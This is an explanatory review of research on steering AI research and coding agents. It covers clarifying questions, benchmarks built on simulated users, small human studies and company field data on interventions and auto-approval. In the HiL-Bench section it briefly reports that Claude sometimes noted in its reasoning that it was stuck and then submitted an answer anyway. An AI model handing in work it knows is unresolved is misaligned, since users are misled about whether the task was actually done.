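Twelve graduate students in computer science and language processing also judged the reports. They made 58 comparisons between a SteER report and a competitor's, with the user's profile and checklist beside them. They preferred SteER for alignment in about 86% to 90% of cases and for focus in about 83%. The students' judgments matter because the automatic judge was only a rough guide, and its scores on individual checklist items had a correlation of 0.34 with theirs. But the students saw only finished reports, and SteER didn't interrupt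 anyone in the study, so the study provides no evidence on whether the pauses came at good moments or were worth the interruption.

### Agents trained to ask

SteER's designers manually set how much an interruption counts against asking. An agent can also learn when to ask through rewards and penalties. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make precise programming and research tasks vague. A simulated user kept the precise version and answered the agent's questions.

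The agent earned its main reward for a correct result, and a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to investigate. Under this scheme, the agent could ask the bus manager which route worries her without penalty, but it would be penalized heavily for asking her the battery's capacity at fifteen below zero, since finding that out is the agent's job.

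After training, the agent asked at least one question in 85% of the vague research tasks, up from 51%, but still seldom asked when the request was precise. It answered 26.6% of the vague research tasks correctly, compared with 18.2% before training and 22.5% for GPT-5. An agent trained without the reward for good questions answered only 23.0% correctly. These tasks have short, checkable answers, so the results measure accuracy and don't directly measure report alignment.

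The agent's training in when to ask questions did not carry over fully to real users. Sun and colleagues had 33 participants with programming experience try the agent on coding tasks. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions, but some complained of generic or excessive questions. The agent also asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the untrained model did, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated user's inaccurate estimates of effort.

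An agent may be able to avoid some questions by searching its stored memories of the user. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) trains an agent to choose among searching such memories, asking the user, and stopping. The penalty weight is 0.04 for a question and 0.01 for a memory search.

An agent can learn what to ask without learning whether to ask. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) trained a small model to question the user before a research agent starts, but fixed the number of questions in advance. In tests with a simulated user, the reports improved as the number of questions rose from three to nine, then got worse at twelve. With nine questions, the overall quality score of OpenAI's research agent rose from 36.6 to 44.9, compared with 40.3 when OpenAI's own module asked the questions. Few users would answer nine questions about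 a one-line request, and the score doesn't account for the time they would spend answering.

### Asking when information is missing

Doubt can also trigger questions directly, the opposite of its effect in SteER. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a model rates how much the request leaves open before it takes each action. Zero means there is exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. The model must ask once the rating reaches a set threshold. This threshold serves the same purpose as C0, but the method works only if the model can recognise what it hasn't been told.

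Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a separate agent to decide when to ask. They removed details from real software problems and had one agent repair the code while another watched its work for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study, an agent that could not ask solved 54.8%, and one with the full description solved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the missing details.

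The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest it solved 76.9%, about the same as the agent without questions (77.6%), so staying silent there barely affected its success rate. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked on 87% of them and averaged 8.71 questions, against 3.06 for Claude on the tasks where it asked. The success rate alone doesn't show this extra burden on the user. The original abstract of *Ask or Assume?* described the system's uncertainty as well calibrated, meaning that its doubts matched its real chance of error. The revised abstract applies the phrase only to "information-seeking behavior", a weaker claim about when the system asks.

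The method did much worse in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with four models on shorter programming requests, using a list of the necessary questions. On average it asked only 23.6% of those questions, and about a third of the questions it asked were on the list.

CONTRA asks a question only if the answer would change the program. For each possible question, it generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. The question remains a candidate if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer produce a different output from most programs for the other. CONTRA asked only 38.0% of the necessary questions, and 45.4% of the questions it asked were necessary.

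This test comes closer than SteER's formula to measuring the value of an answer, because it checks whether the answer would make a difference. But it is much easier to run on code than on a research report. To learn whether the manager's answer would change the report, an agent might have to do most of the research twice. It could instead compare two draft plans, one for each reading of "worth it", but different plans may still lead to the same recommendation.

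## How is steering tested with simulated users?

Most benchmarks for research agents pair a fixed request with a reference answer or a list of scoring criteria. The agent works alone, so if the bus agent stopped to ask the transport manager what "worth it" means, nobody would reply. It would also have little reason to ask, because benchmark designers try to write complete requests. The requests in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of report-writing tasks, are about 800 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

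A fixed request also hides guessing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent scores the same whether it fills a gap with a lucky guess or asks.

Researchers usually test steering by having a language model play the user. The test needs a user who knows things the agent doesn't and who treats every agent alike. People are expensive, and answering one agent's questions gives them clearer ideas about the task, so they may treat the next agent differently.

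### The design of IDRBench

Feng and colleagues built IDRBench from 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, half in Chinese and half in English, across 22 fields. Each task comes with a finished report that represents what the user wanted. These reports are apparently AI-written, because DeepResearch Bench selected its reference reports from the output of Google's research agent in April 2025. Feng and colleagues describe each report as one reasonable outcome among others.

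A language model then shortened each request by 10% to 90%, and the researchers checked the results. One original request about gut bacteria includes questions about which harmful bacteria matter and what toxins they produce. The short version is about how knowledge of probiotics, prebiotics and harmful bacteria can guide diet. An agent that receives the short version cannot know that the user wants a passage on toxins, although it might include one anyway.

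Each model does every task twice, once alone and once with permission to ask the simulated user questions. When allowed to ask, it can pause once during planning, three times during research and once before writing. It can ask up to two questions per pause, or ten in total. Before each possible pause, the model weighs the benefit of asking against the burden on the user.

The simulated user, played by GPT-5.1, reads the target report and is told to guide the agent towards a report "as similar as possible to the expected report". It answers each question in the first person, in under 50 words, and must not mention the report or invent requirements. If a question concerns something minor, it redirects the agent to the report's main focus, so even a badly chosen question can get a good answer. For example, if the bus agent asked whether to include the history of electric buses, the user would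 reply that history matters little and that she needs winter range and charging costs.

### How IDRBench scores a report

IDRBench uses five measures of how closely the agent's report matches the target report. Four compare the reports as a whole, by sentence, by paragraph and by 300-token chunk. For the fifth, GPT-4.1 rates from 0 to 5 how well each report covers each of 8 to 20 topics taken from the original, unshortened request. IDRBench then divides the agent's rating on each topic by the target's and caps the result at 1.

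The paragraph score shows how the comparisons by piece work:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

P, for precision, is the share of paragraphs in the agent's report that have a close match in the target. R, for recall, is the share of the target's paragraphs that have a close match in the agent's report. To find matches, a program turns each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. It rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1 and counts a score of at least 0.8 (an original cosine of at least 0.6) as a match.

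Suppose 24 of the target's 40 paragraphs match paragraphs in the bus report, and 27 of the bus report's 60 paragraphs match paragraphs in the target. Then R is 0.60, P is 0.45 and F1 is about 0.51, or 51 on the benchmark's scale. A useful paragraph on leasing would lower P if the target didn't discuss leasing. A paragraph with the wrong winter range would probably still match, because it covers the same subject as one with the correct range.

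The overall score is the unweighted average of the five measures. To measure interaction cost, the benchmark counts pauses and the tokens in questions and answers, but not the user's time.

### What asking gained

| Model | Score alone | Score with questions | Gain | Pauses used, of 5 | Tasks better / worse, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 3.37 | 1.32 | 63 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 4.96 | 1.93 | 77 / 18 |
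| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 6.43 | 3.41 | 72 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 5.29 | 2.70 | 74 / 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 7.97 | 1.08 | 77 / 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 5.71 | 3.10 | 65 / 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 10.96 | 4.62 | 93 / 6 |

Every model improved on all five measures. The average gain was 6.39 points, with a 95% interval of 5.09 to 7.82. GPT-5.1 led when the models worked alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led when they could ask. Llama 4 Maverick still finished last but gained the most, perhaps because it had the most room to improve.

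Asking more questions did not reliably lead to a larger gain. Grok gained nearly eight points with about one pause per task, while Qwen paused three times as often and gained less. Asking questions more than doubled the estimated cost of a Claude report, from $0.99 to $2.22, but added half a cent to the cost of a Llama report.

Planning was the most useful stage for questions. On a subset of 30 tasks, a single pause during planning gave Llama about 90% of the gain it got from all three stages together, compared with 44% for Gemini.

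Across all models and tasks, the score rose in 74.4% of cases, fell in 19.9% and stayed within half a point in the rest. The questions may not have caused all of the falls, because two runs of the same agent on the same request produce different reports. Feng and colleagues note that their interval covers variation between tasks but not between repeated runs. They report an average of 72.89 for Grok in one experiment and 74.68 in another, for what appears to be the same setup on the same 30 tasks, which suggests that variation between runs matters. Scores on individual tasks must vary more than these averages do. A second run without questions would show how often scores fall by chance.

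### How much of the gain is built in

IDRBench removes information from the request, and the agent can recover it reliably only by asking. A single report then guides the simulated user's answers and serves as the standard for scoring. It would be surprising if asking questions did not help under these conditions, but the benchmark can measure how much different models gain from it.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user was revealing the content of the target report. In the English tasks, the longest string of words that an answer shared with the report averaged 4.62 words. GPT-5.5 classified 1,816 answers and found that 38 (2.09%) contained findings or other content that belonged in the report, while the rest expressed preferences. Scores changed little when another model played the user, or when the user saw only a summary with 10% to 20% of the private material.

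These checks make copying an unlikely explanation. But the classifier counted guidance on scope, format and priorities as legitimate, and such guidance can describe the outline of the target report. An agent that learns the outline will match more of the target's paragraphs without finding better evidence.

The benchmark also doesn't test the agent working alone with the full request. Gemini's score rose from 73.45 to 79.89 by asking questions, but its score with the full request is unknown. If that score is 80, the user could have achieved the same result by typing a longer request. If it is 75, the conversation brought out something the full request lacked, which is possible because the simulated user knows the whole report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) pairs full research requests with vaguer versions and describes the effect of vagueness on open-ended reports as still unclear.

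In a small test, two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks in place of the simulated user. The average score was 71.25 without questions, 76.76 with the people's answers and 78.42 with the simulated user's. The people's answers raised the score about three quarters as much as the simulated user's did. The people had not seen the simulated answers, but Feng and colleagues do not state whether they had read the target report. If they had, they were following the same instructions as the simulated user, and the test is weak evidence about users with wishes of their own.

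### Tests that include the full request

Benchmarks for programming and office tasks more often compare vague tasks with fully specified ones. AM-Bench (2026) pairs each vague task with a complete version, which serves as the reference. HiL-Bench does the same for 300 programming and database tasks. Its annotators put three to five "blockers" into each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick.

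The agent has a tool for asking a human questions, and a language model plays the human. If a question targets a blocker, the model returns a stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". IDRBench's simulated user, by contrast, gives a useful answer even when the question is poor.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with the same F1 formula. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, with a recall of 61.2%.

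When the request contained all the information, Claude solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on programming tasks.

The drop is this large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, and because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Even so, the comparison separates ability from judgement, which IDRBench cannot do. The models could do most of the tasks and had a way to ask about the gaps, but they did not ask about enough of them. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that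 it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Many of these gaps were invisible at the start. When Claude could ask questions but not look into the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This limits what a designer can learn from IDRBench's result on planning, because shortening a request creates gaps that an agent can suspect immediately, whereas the depot's limited power supply comes up only during the research. *JarvisBench* (2026) selects tasks of the second type, in which the user's decision becomes concrete only after the agent has started work. It excludes tasks that merely leave an obvious detail out of the request.

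HiL-Bench scores depend on both how well an agent asks and how much the answer helps. To measure only the effect of the answer, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, stopped agents from asking and inserted the missing information at fixed points in the run. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, for tasks of 6 to 20 actions with ordinary software tools.

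| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learned the goal at its first or second action did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. When the agent learned the goal 30% of the way through the task, about three quarters of the benefit was gone. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, but agents that received it 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never received it. The samples are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each type of information.

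On the study's code repair tasks, agents that learned a missing rule 90% of the way through solved 68%, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions this late would not help much if the model had misunderstood the goal.

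### Interruptions from the user

In all these tests, the simulated user speaks only when the agent asks or at a moment the researchers choose. The bus manager's message at minute 6 differs because she interrupts work that rests on a wrong assumption. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of interruption in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on websites modelled on real types, such as an online shop and a map service.

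A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. The agent first works on the initial request alone. The test then replays the first 60% of that run, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. In the comparison run, the agent never receives the message, but the benchmark still scores the result against the revised request.

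When the simulated user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% in the comparison runs. This gap is expected because Zou and colleagues checked that each message was needed to get the right answer. The failures after the message are more informative. In one task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times when the user names a new starting point. An agent that fails leaves the old address in the form and reports times for the wrong route, even though it may have acknowledged the message.

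Across the six models, the message adding a requirement turned 271 of 990 runs from failure into success and 20 from success into failure. Those 20 were 19% of the 105 runs that had succeeded without the message. Chance may again explain part of this.

Zou and colleagues also divided the missing information among three messages. Opus's score rose from 5.45% with no messages to 41.82% with all three. DeepSeek-V3.1's score reached 21.21% after the second message and fell to 20.61% after the third, a difference of about one task. The scripted user in these tests is always right and never interrupts unnecessarily, so the results only show how agents handle correct, necessary interruptions.

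### Magentic-UI and help with the method

A user can also help an agent after giving it a complete request. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft system in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides work among agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team. The user can edit the plan before the work starts, pause the work, or take over the agent's browser and hand it back. The system asks for approval before an action that might be irreversible. It asks for other help only when a request is unclear or the other agents have failed.

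Mozannar and colleagues ran their test on 162 questions from GAIA, the benchmark Yang and Weng used to test ResearStudio. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. Neither simulated user had tools.

| Condition | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
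| Agent alone | 30.3% | none |
| With the stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With the user who had the plan | 51.9% | 10% |

These results do not fit well with Mozannar and colleagues' interpretation that light human feedback can greatly improve performance, because most of the gain must have come from something other than the agent's requests for help. With the stronger model as the simulated user, the agent asked for help in about 7 tasks but solved about 20 more than it did alone. With the other simulated user, it asked for help in about 16 tasks and solved about 35 more.

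One possible source is the user's comments on the plan before the work began. Another is the test's rule that the simulated user gives a final answer if the agent does not. The user with the human-written plans gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, and those plans often contain the correct answer. The researchers adjusted the user's instructions to prevent it from revealing answers and report that it revealed them in 6% of tasks, but this check covers only tasks where the agent gave the final answer. The 51.9% therefore combines steering with answers from the user, and the published figures do not separate them.

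The other condition lacks a comparison with the stronger model doing the work itself. On GAIA's separate test questions, Magentic-UI running on o4-mini scored 42.5% alone, close to the 42.6% in this condition. The two sets of questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but changing the model might have helped as much as adding a user.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. But a real user can also be wrong, and seldom has a written solution to the problem. The bus manager, for example, knows about the mountain pass but has no plan for calculating the battery's capacity in the cold.

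### Simulated users compared with people

The best evidence on how simulated users differ from people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tasks about flights and online orders. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users.

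The simulated customers tended to provide names and order numbers at once, while people gave less information per message. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The models also expressed less frustration than people did when the agent made a mistake. Telling one of the models about these differences, to make it behave more like a person, improved some features but worsened the overall match.

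Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people from four countries a set of online-order tasks. On tasks the agent had never solved with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks it had solved with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the gap between simulated and human results may come from the method, because the same simulated runs were used to sort the tasks by difficulty and to compare with the human results, and each difficulty level contained only three tasks. Some tasks probably landed in the lowest group by chance.

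Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the user. In IDRBench, the choice of model made little difference, perhaps because every model worked from the same report. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American English, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English.

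Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research tasks. The difference between simulated and real users could be larger there, because a customer knows which order to return, while someone who asks for research often doesn't know what the report should contain. IDRBench's simulated user replies immediately and never misses a question. It also knows from the start what the finished report should contain, and its wishes never change. SteER's simulated user had a similar advantage because it could consult the judge's checklist.

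Simulated users can still show whether an agent asks about a known gap and uses the reply, under the same conditions for every agent. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, uses its answering model only to check whether the agent can obtain the missing information by asking, and says the model "is not a simulation of stakeholder interaction."

To support claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. IDRBench's test with two people covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether people would rank the seven models in the same order as in simulation.

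## What happens when real people do the steering?

The evidence on how real people steer agents comes from small experiments and from company records of agents at work. The records cover far more people, but mostly in programming, and they contain more information about how often people step in than about what their help achieved.

### How Deep Cognition involves the user

Deep Cognition, an experimental system that Ye and colleagues built in 2025, shows a draft report on the left of the screen and the agent's reasoning, search terms and sources on the right. The user can press "Pause" at any point, add a requirement or name a source to read, then let the agent continue. If the request is vague, the agent asks multiple-choice questions, with room for a longer answer.

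Three agents divide the work. The research agent decides what to do next and writes the report. Before writing, it lists quality criteria, and afterwards it checks the draft against each one. The browsing agent takes the top five results of each search, opens the promising ones and extracts the relevant passages. The preference agent tracks which queries the user rewrites, which pages she picks and what changes she requests in the report. The other two agents then adapt their searches, page choices and writing to her habits.

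None of this requires retraining, because the record of the user's behaviour is added to the text the language model reads. If the bus manager repeatedly chose transit agencies' test results over manufacturers' brochures, the browsing agent would start to favour the agencies' results without being asked. The inference can be wrong, since she might skip a page only because she has already read it. A version of the paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, *Interaction as Intelligence*, describes a working memory that ranks such material by fixed rules and a time-sensitive score, to keep the most useful parts in the model's limited context.

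### The ratings from 13 students

Ye and colleagues hired 13 graduate students for their first test. Each student brought a loosely defined research question, worked on it with Deep Cognition for up to 30 minutes, and put the same question to the research agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Deep Cognition's interface has an "Edit" button for changing the report, but under the study's instructions, the students could not modify the final report by hand and had to guide the agent instead.

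The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the first column involves human help during the run.

| Quality of the report | Deep Cognition with a student | Deep Cognition without interaction | Gemini | OpenAI | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Up-to-date research | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Coverage | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
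| Depth | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Helpfulness | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Across the six qualities, Deep Cognition averaged 4.1 when a student steered it and 2.5 without interaction, a gain of 63%. Gemini averaged 4.3 without steering. On these ratings, steering raised a weak system's score almost to that of a strong one, but the comparison doesn't show whether steering would improve a system that already works well.

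The low score for relevance is surprising, because steering should bring a report closer to what the user wants. One possible reason is that the rating guide defines relevance by the original question, while some students changed their question. One student began by asking about trends in interfaces that make machine learning easier to interpret, but ended up wanting to know which fields the researchers in that area had moved into. A report that followed this change could lose marks for relevance.

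The size of the gain is doubtful for other reasons. Students were told to aim for 4 or 5 points on every quality before they stopped, so they were rating reports they had been asked to bring up to that standard. They also knew which system had produced which report. Finally, Deep Cognition without interaction isn't among the four systems listed in the study protocol, so it is unclear whether the students rated that version under the same conditions.

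Students also rated their experience with each system. Deep Cognition scored 5.00 for transparency and 4.62 for ease of collaboration, while Gemini scored 4.00 and 3.23. The paper's results section reports these leads as 25.0% and 43.0% relative to Gemini's scores, but the abstract reports 20.0% and 27.7%, which match the gaps as percentages of the five-point scale.

These ratings seem to mix specific judgements with a general impression. Ye and colleagues list Gemini as having no real-time intervention, yet the students gave it 3.77 out of 5 for that feature. Like the 15 people who tried InterDeepResearch, the students enjoyed having control. Over 90% of the students agreed that interaction improved the report, but 62% were highly willing to use the system.

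The observations of when students stepped in may be more useful than the scores. Students joined in while the agent was clarifying the question, when they knew of a source it should read, and when it found a page worth a closer look. They left it alone while it reasoned or summarised. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that questions help most during planning. Eight students also said the agent had covered aspects they hadn't expected. IDRBench's simulated user could not learn from an agent's questions in this way.

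### Twenty-two questions with known answers

The second test uses no ratings. Ye and colleagues took 22 questions, two from each of the 11 categories in BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese.

| Condition | Correct answers, of 22 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Cognition alone | 9 | 40.9% |
| With four people of middle-school-level knowledge | 10 | 45.5% |
| With four graduate-level participants | 16 | 72.7% |
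| Gemini alone | 9 | 40.9% |
| OpenAI alone | 9 | 40.9% |
| Grok 3 alone | 5 | 22.7% |

Both groups had the same pause button and view of the agent's reasoning, but one group added one correct answer and the other added seven. If the result holds up, how much steering helps depends heavily on what the person knows.

However, the samples are too small for precise estimates. Each question is worth 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 87% for the graduates' score and from about 23% to 61% for the agent alone. With only four people in each group, one exceptionally good searcher could also account for much of the difference. The groups may have differed in patience and search experience as well as knowledge.

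It is also unclear how the graduates got their seven extra answers. They may have redirected the agent when it was searching in the wrong place, rejected wrong answers until it found a better one, or worked out some answers themselves. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a human-alone condition, in which the same graduates answered the questions with an ordinary search engine. If they had also scored 16 without the agent, it would have added nothing to their accuracy, though it might have saved them time. Without that condition, the test cannot establish complementarity, meaning that person and agent together do better than either does alone.

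The abstract reports that Deep Cognition improved on competing systems by 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points, but in that comparison it had expert help and they had none. It answered 16 questions correctly, against nine each for Gemini and OpenAI and five for Grok. The most informative comparison is with Deep Cognition's own score of nine without help, because only the human involvement differs. That gain might be much larger or smaller with the much stronger models of late 2026.

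### Other comparisons of assisted and autonomous research

Two earlier studies also compared the same kind of agent with and without people. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) let a person and an agent act in a shared workspace without taking turns. Each pair planned a trip, analysed tables or wrote the related-work section of a paper. Real users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for tables and 66% for related work.

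These win rates cover only sessions that delivered a result. If a person and an agent misunderstood each other and never finished, the session doesn't count against collaboration. Users also judged work they had helped shape, and may have liked it better for that reason.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) automated machine-learning projects from reading the literature to running experiments and writing the paper. In its "co-pilot" mode, a researcher gave feedback at each stage. The papers' overall rating rose by about half a point on a conference-style ten-point scale. Researchers chose the topics of some of the guided papers themselves, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

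Both studies used models from 2024, and neither had people do the tasks alone. Their value is now mainly historical. Agents at the time often got stuck or misread instructions, and a person could easily get them back on track. The benefit of this kind of help should shrink as agents improve, but the benefit of giving an agent information it can't find itself may not.

A more recent example is Google DeepMind's extended Co-Scientist, a system of several agents that proposes ideas, plans experiments and writes papers. The Japanese site TechFeed reported in 2026 that researchers led the work in materials science, shared it with the system in biology, and let the system work alone in computer science. In the materials project, Co-Scientist produced a recipe for making a very thin layered material without the usual toxic etching. Getting close to the intended structure took 25 rounds of human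 feedback, and the researchers had not yet confirmed the arrangement of the atoms.

The three modes can't be compared because each was tried in a different field. If the computer science project went more smoothly, that might be because an agent can run a program and see the result at once, while a furnace takes hours and needs someone to load it. To measure what the 25 rounds of feedback contributed, the researchers would have to run the system on the same synthesis problem without that feedback.

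### How often people interrupt a working agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids the artificial setting of an experiment by using field data from millions of interactions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and through the company's public API. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could let it act without asking, which the study calls auto-approval.

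Blockchain News reports that new users chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Both trends probably reflect a change in how people supervise. People who check every action beforehand can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas people who let the agent run have to interrupt when something looks wrong. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that agents make more mistakes with experienced users.

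It is also unclear how much of the rise in auto-approval reflects growing trust. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may be changing the default because they prefer more independence. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start.

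Most of these turns are also much shorter than a research run. The median lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. An interruption rate averaged over all turns is therefore weak evidence of what people do in a twenty-minute run like the bus manager's.

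ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* highlights the finding that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss more than half of the chances for a person to steer.

gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that human interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session can fall even if experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns, if their sessions are shorter. For example, a hypothetical user who interrupts 5% of 60 turns does so three times in a session, while one who interrupts 9% of 20 turns does so about twice. Staff at an AI company may also learn faster than other users which tasks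 to give an agent.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. One argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability were the only limit. Another is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that a model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. But as Anthropic points out, that estimate measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. A model that can finish such a task some of the time may still need supervision, because the user doesn't know in advance which attempts will fail.

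Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. Approving a request doesn't change the agent's next step, so it isn't steering as defined here, and dropping most of these requests takes away little steering. But the change makes later figures harder to interpret, because a rise in sessions without manual approval might now mean only that people kept the default.

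### Tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI's records are closer to research because they come from its own research organization, but they too mainly concern coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts tasks by how long each would take a person. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

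OpenAI's 18 November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts the tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The figures rose sharply in seven months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
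| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The article's summary describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% also includes tasks that succeeded with help, such as one where a researcher corrected the agent once and got working code.

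OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone. Researchers may have learned to write clearer requests and avoid tasks that agents handle badly, which would raise the rate. They may also have become more ambitious and assigned harder tasks within the same time band, which would lower it.

The rate also depends on how much attention each agent gets. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. People who supervise several agents cannot follow each one closely. They will skip some interventions that would have made no difference, and those tasks will count as finished unaided. The rate can therefore rise somewhat even if the agent's ability stays the same.

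This explanation is unlikely to account for the whole increase, because a task counts only if the agent succeeds. Unaided completion doubled in the shorter band and nearly tripled in the longer one, and OpenAI's earlier analysis, which used a different method, also found rising success rates. Agents at OpenAI probably need less help with a task of a given length now than they did in the spring.

Google DeepMind published a figure that seems to conflict with this. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer the agent or contribute to the work, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October report on that model's safety and security.

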